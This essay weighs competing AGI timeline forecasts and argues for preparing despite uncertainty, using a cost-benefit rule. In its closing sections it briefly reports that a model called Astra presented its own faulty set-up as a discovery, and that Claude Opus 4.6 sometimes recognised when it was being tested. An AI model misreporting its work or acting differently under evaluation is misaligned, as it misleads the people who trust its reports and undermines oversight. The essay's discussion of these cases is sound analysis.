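Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has expected human-level AI around 2028 since at least 2011, mainly because he thought growth in computing power and data would make it possible. In November 2026, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He defines minimal AGI as a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, so it wouldn't have to match the best scientists.

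Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, wants a system with the full range of human mental abilities. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he used to expect it in three to five years. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026).

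One test of invention would be to train an AI system only on text from before 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity. This would be far stricter than giving it a maths problem somebody else had posed. In 1911 Einstein calculated how much the Sun's gravity should bend starlight and got about half the right value, because he didn't yet have the idea that space itself is curved. The system would have to find that idea too. The test would be hard to run fairly, though, because far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, and a failure might only reflect that lack of data. The researchers would also know the answer when they chose what to ask, which might help the system succeed.

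The shortest timeline here comes from the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system good enough that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human ones. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was possible.

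Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine the speed of AI's effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones.

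These forecasts are partly compatible, since a laboratory could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while most hospitals and courts carried on much as before. The forecasters disagree mainly about whether skill at checkable tasks will soon carry over to judgement. METR's AI-designed evaluations were useless, which supports Kapoor and colleagues. But Claude Fable's score on Epoch's work test rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, which suggests that the gap could close quickly if the two rounds are comparable. It seems reasonable to take seriously both a timeline of a few years for human-level AI and a considerably longer one.

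### What mistakes cost

A planner doesn't need to know which forecast is right to decide whether to prepare. If a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L should powerful AI arrive early, and the chance of an early arrival is p, the measure is worth taking when

p × L > C

A safety programme that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss is worth it if the chance of that loss is above 1%. Work on measures that take years to build, such as secure computing facilities or reliable tests for dangerous abilities, also has to begin before the evidence is conclusive. A government that waited for AI to pass every test of human-level intelligence could have no time left to build them.

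Overestimating AI also does harm, especially when people respond in ways that are hard to reverse. A radiologist in the United States needs about nine years of medical school and hospital training, so hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice would now be badly short of radiologists. People who expect too much of a model may also trust work they should check, such as the report in which Astra presented its own faulty set-up as a discovery. And if officials repeatedly announce that AGI is a year away, the public may ignore a later warning that is correct.

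The pattern-recognition view can make safety work worse. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised when people were testing it, but a team that thought a language model could only repeat familiar text might never check for this. The label "human-level" can also mislead planners, because a system doesn't have to match people at everything to be dangerous. A model that was excellent at breaking into computers would still be a reason to improve computer security, even if it was very bad at planning projects. Morris and colleagues similarly rate a system's autonomy separately from its ability, because the same model carries different risks as an adviser and as an agent acting alone.

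Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences, with more attention to resilience, which means society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being superintelligent. If that view is right, it would be worthwhile to repair vulnerable software and keep hospitals able to run without their computers. These measures would be at least as useful if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027.
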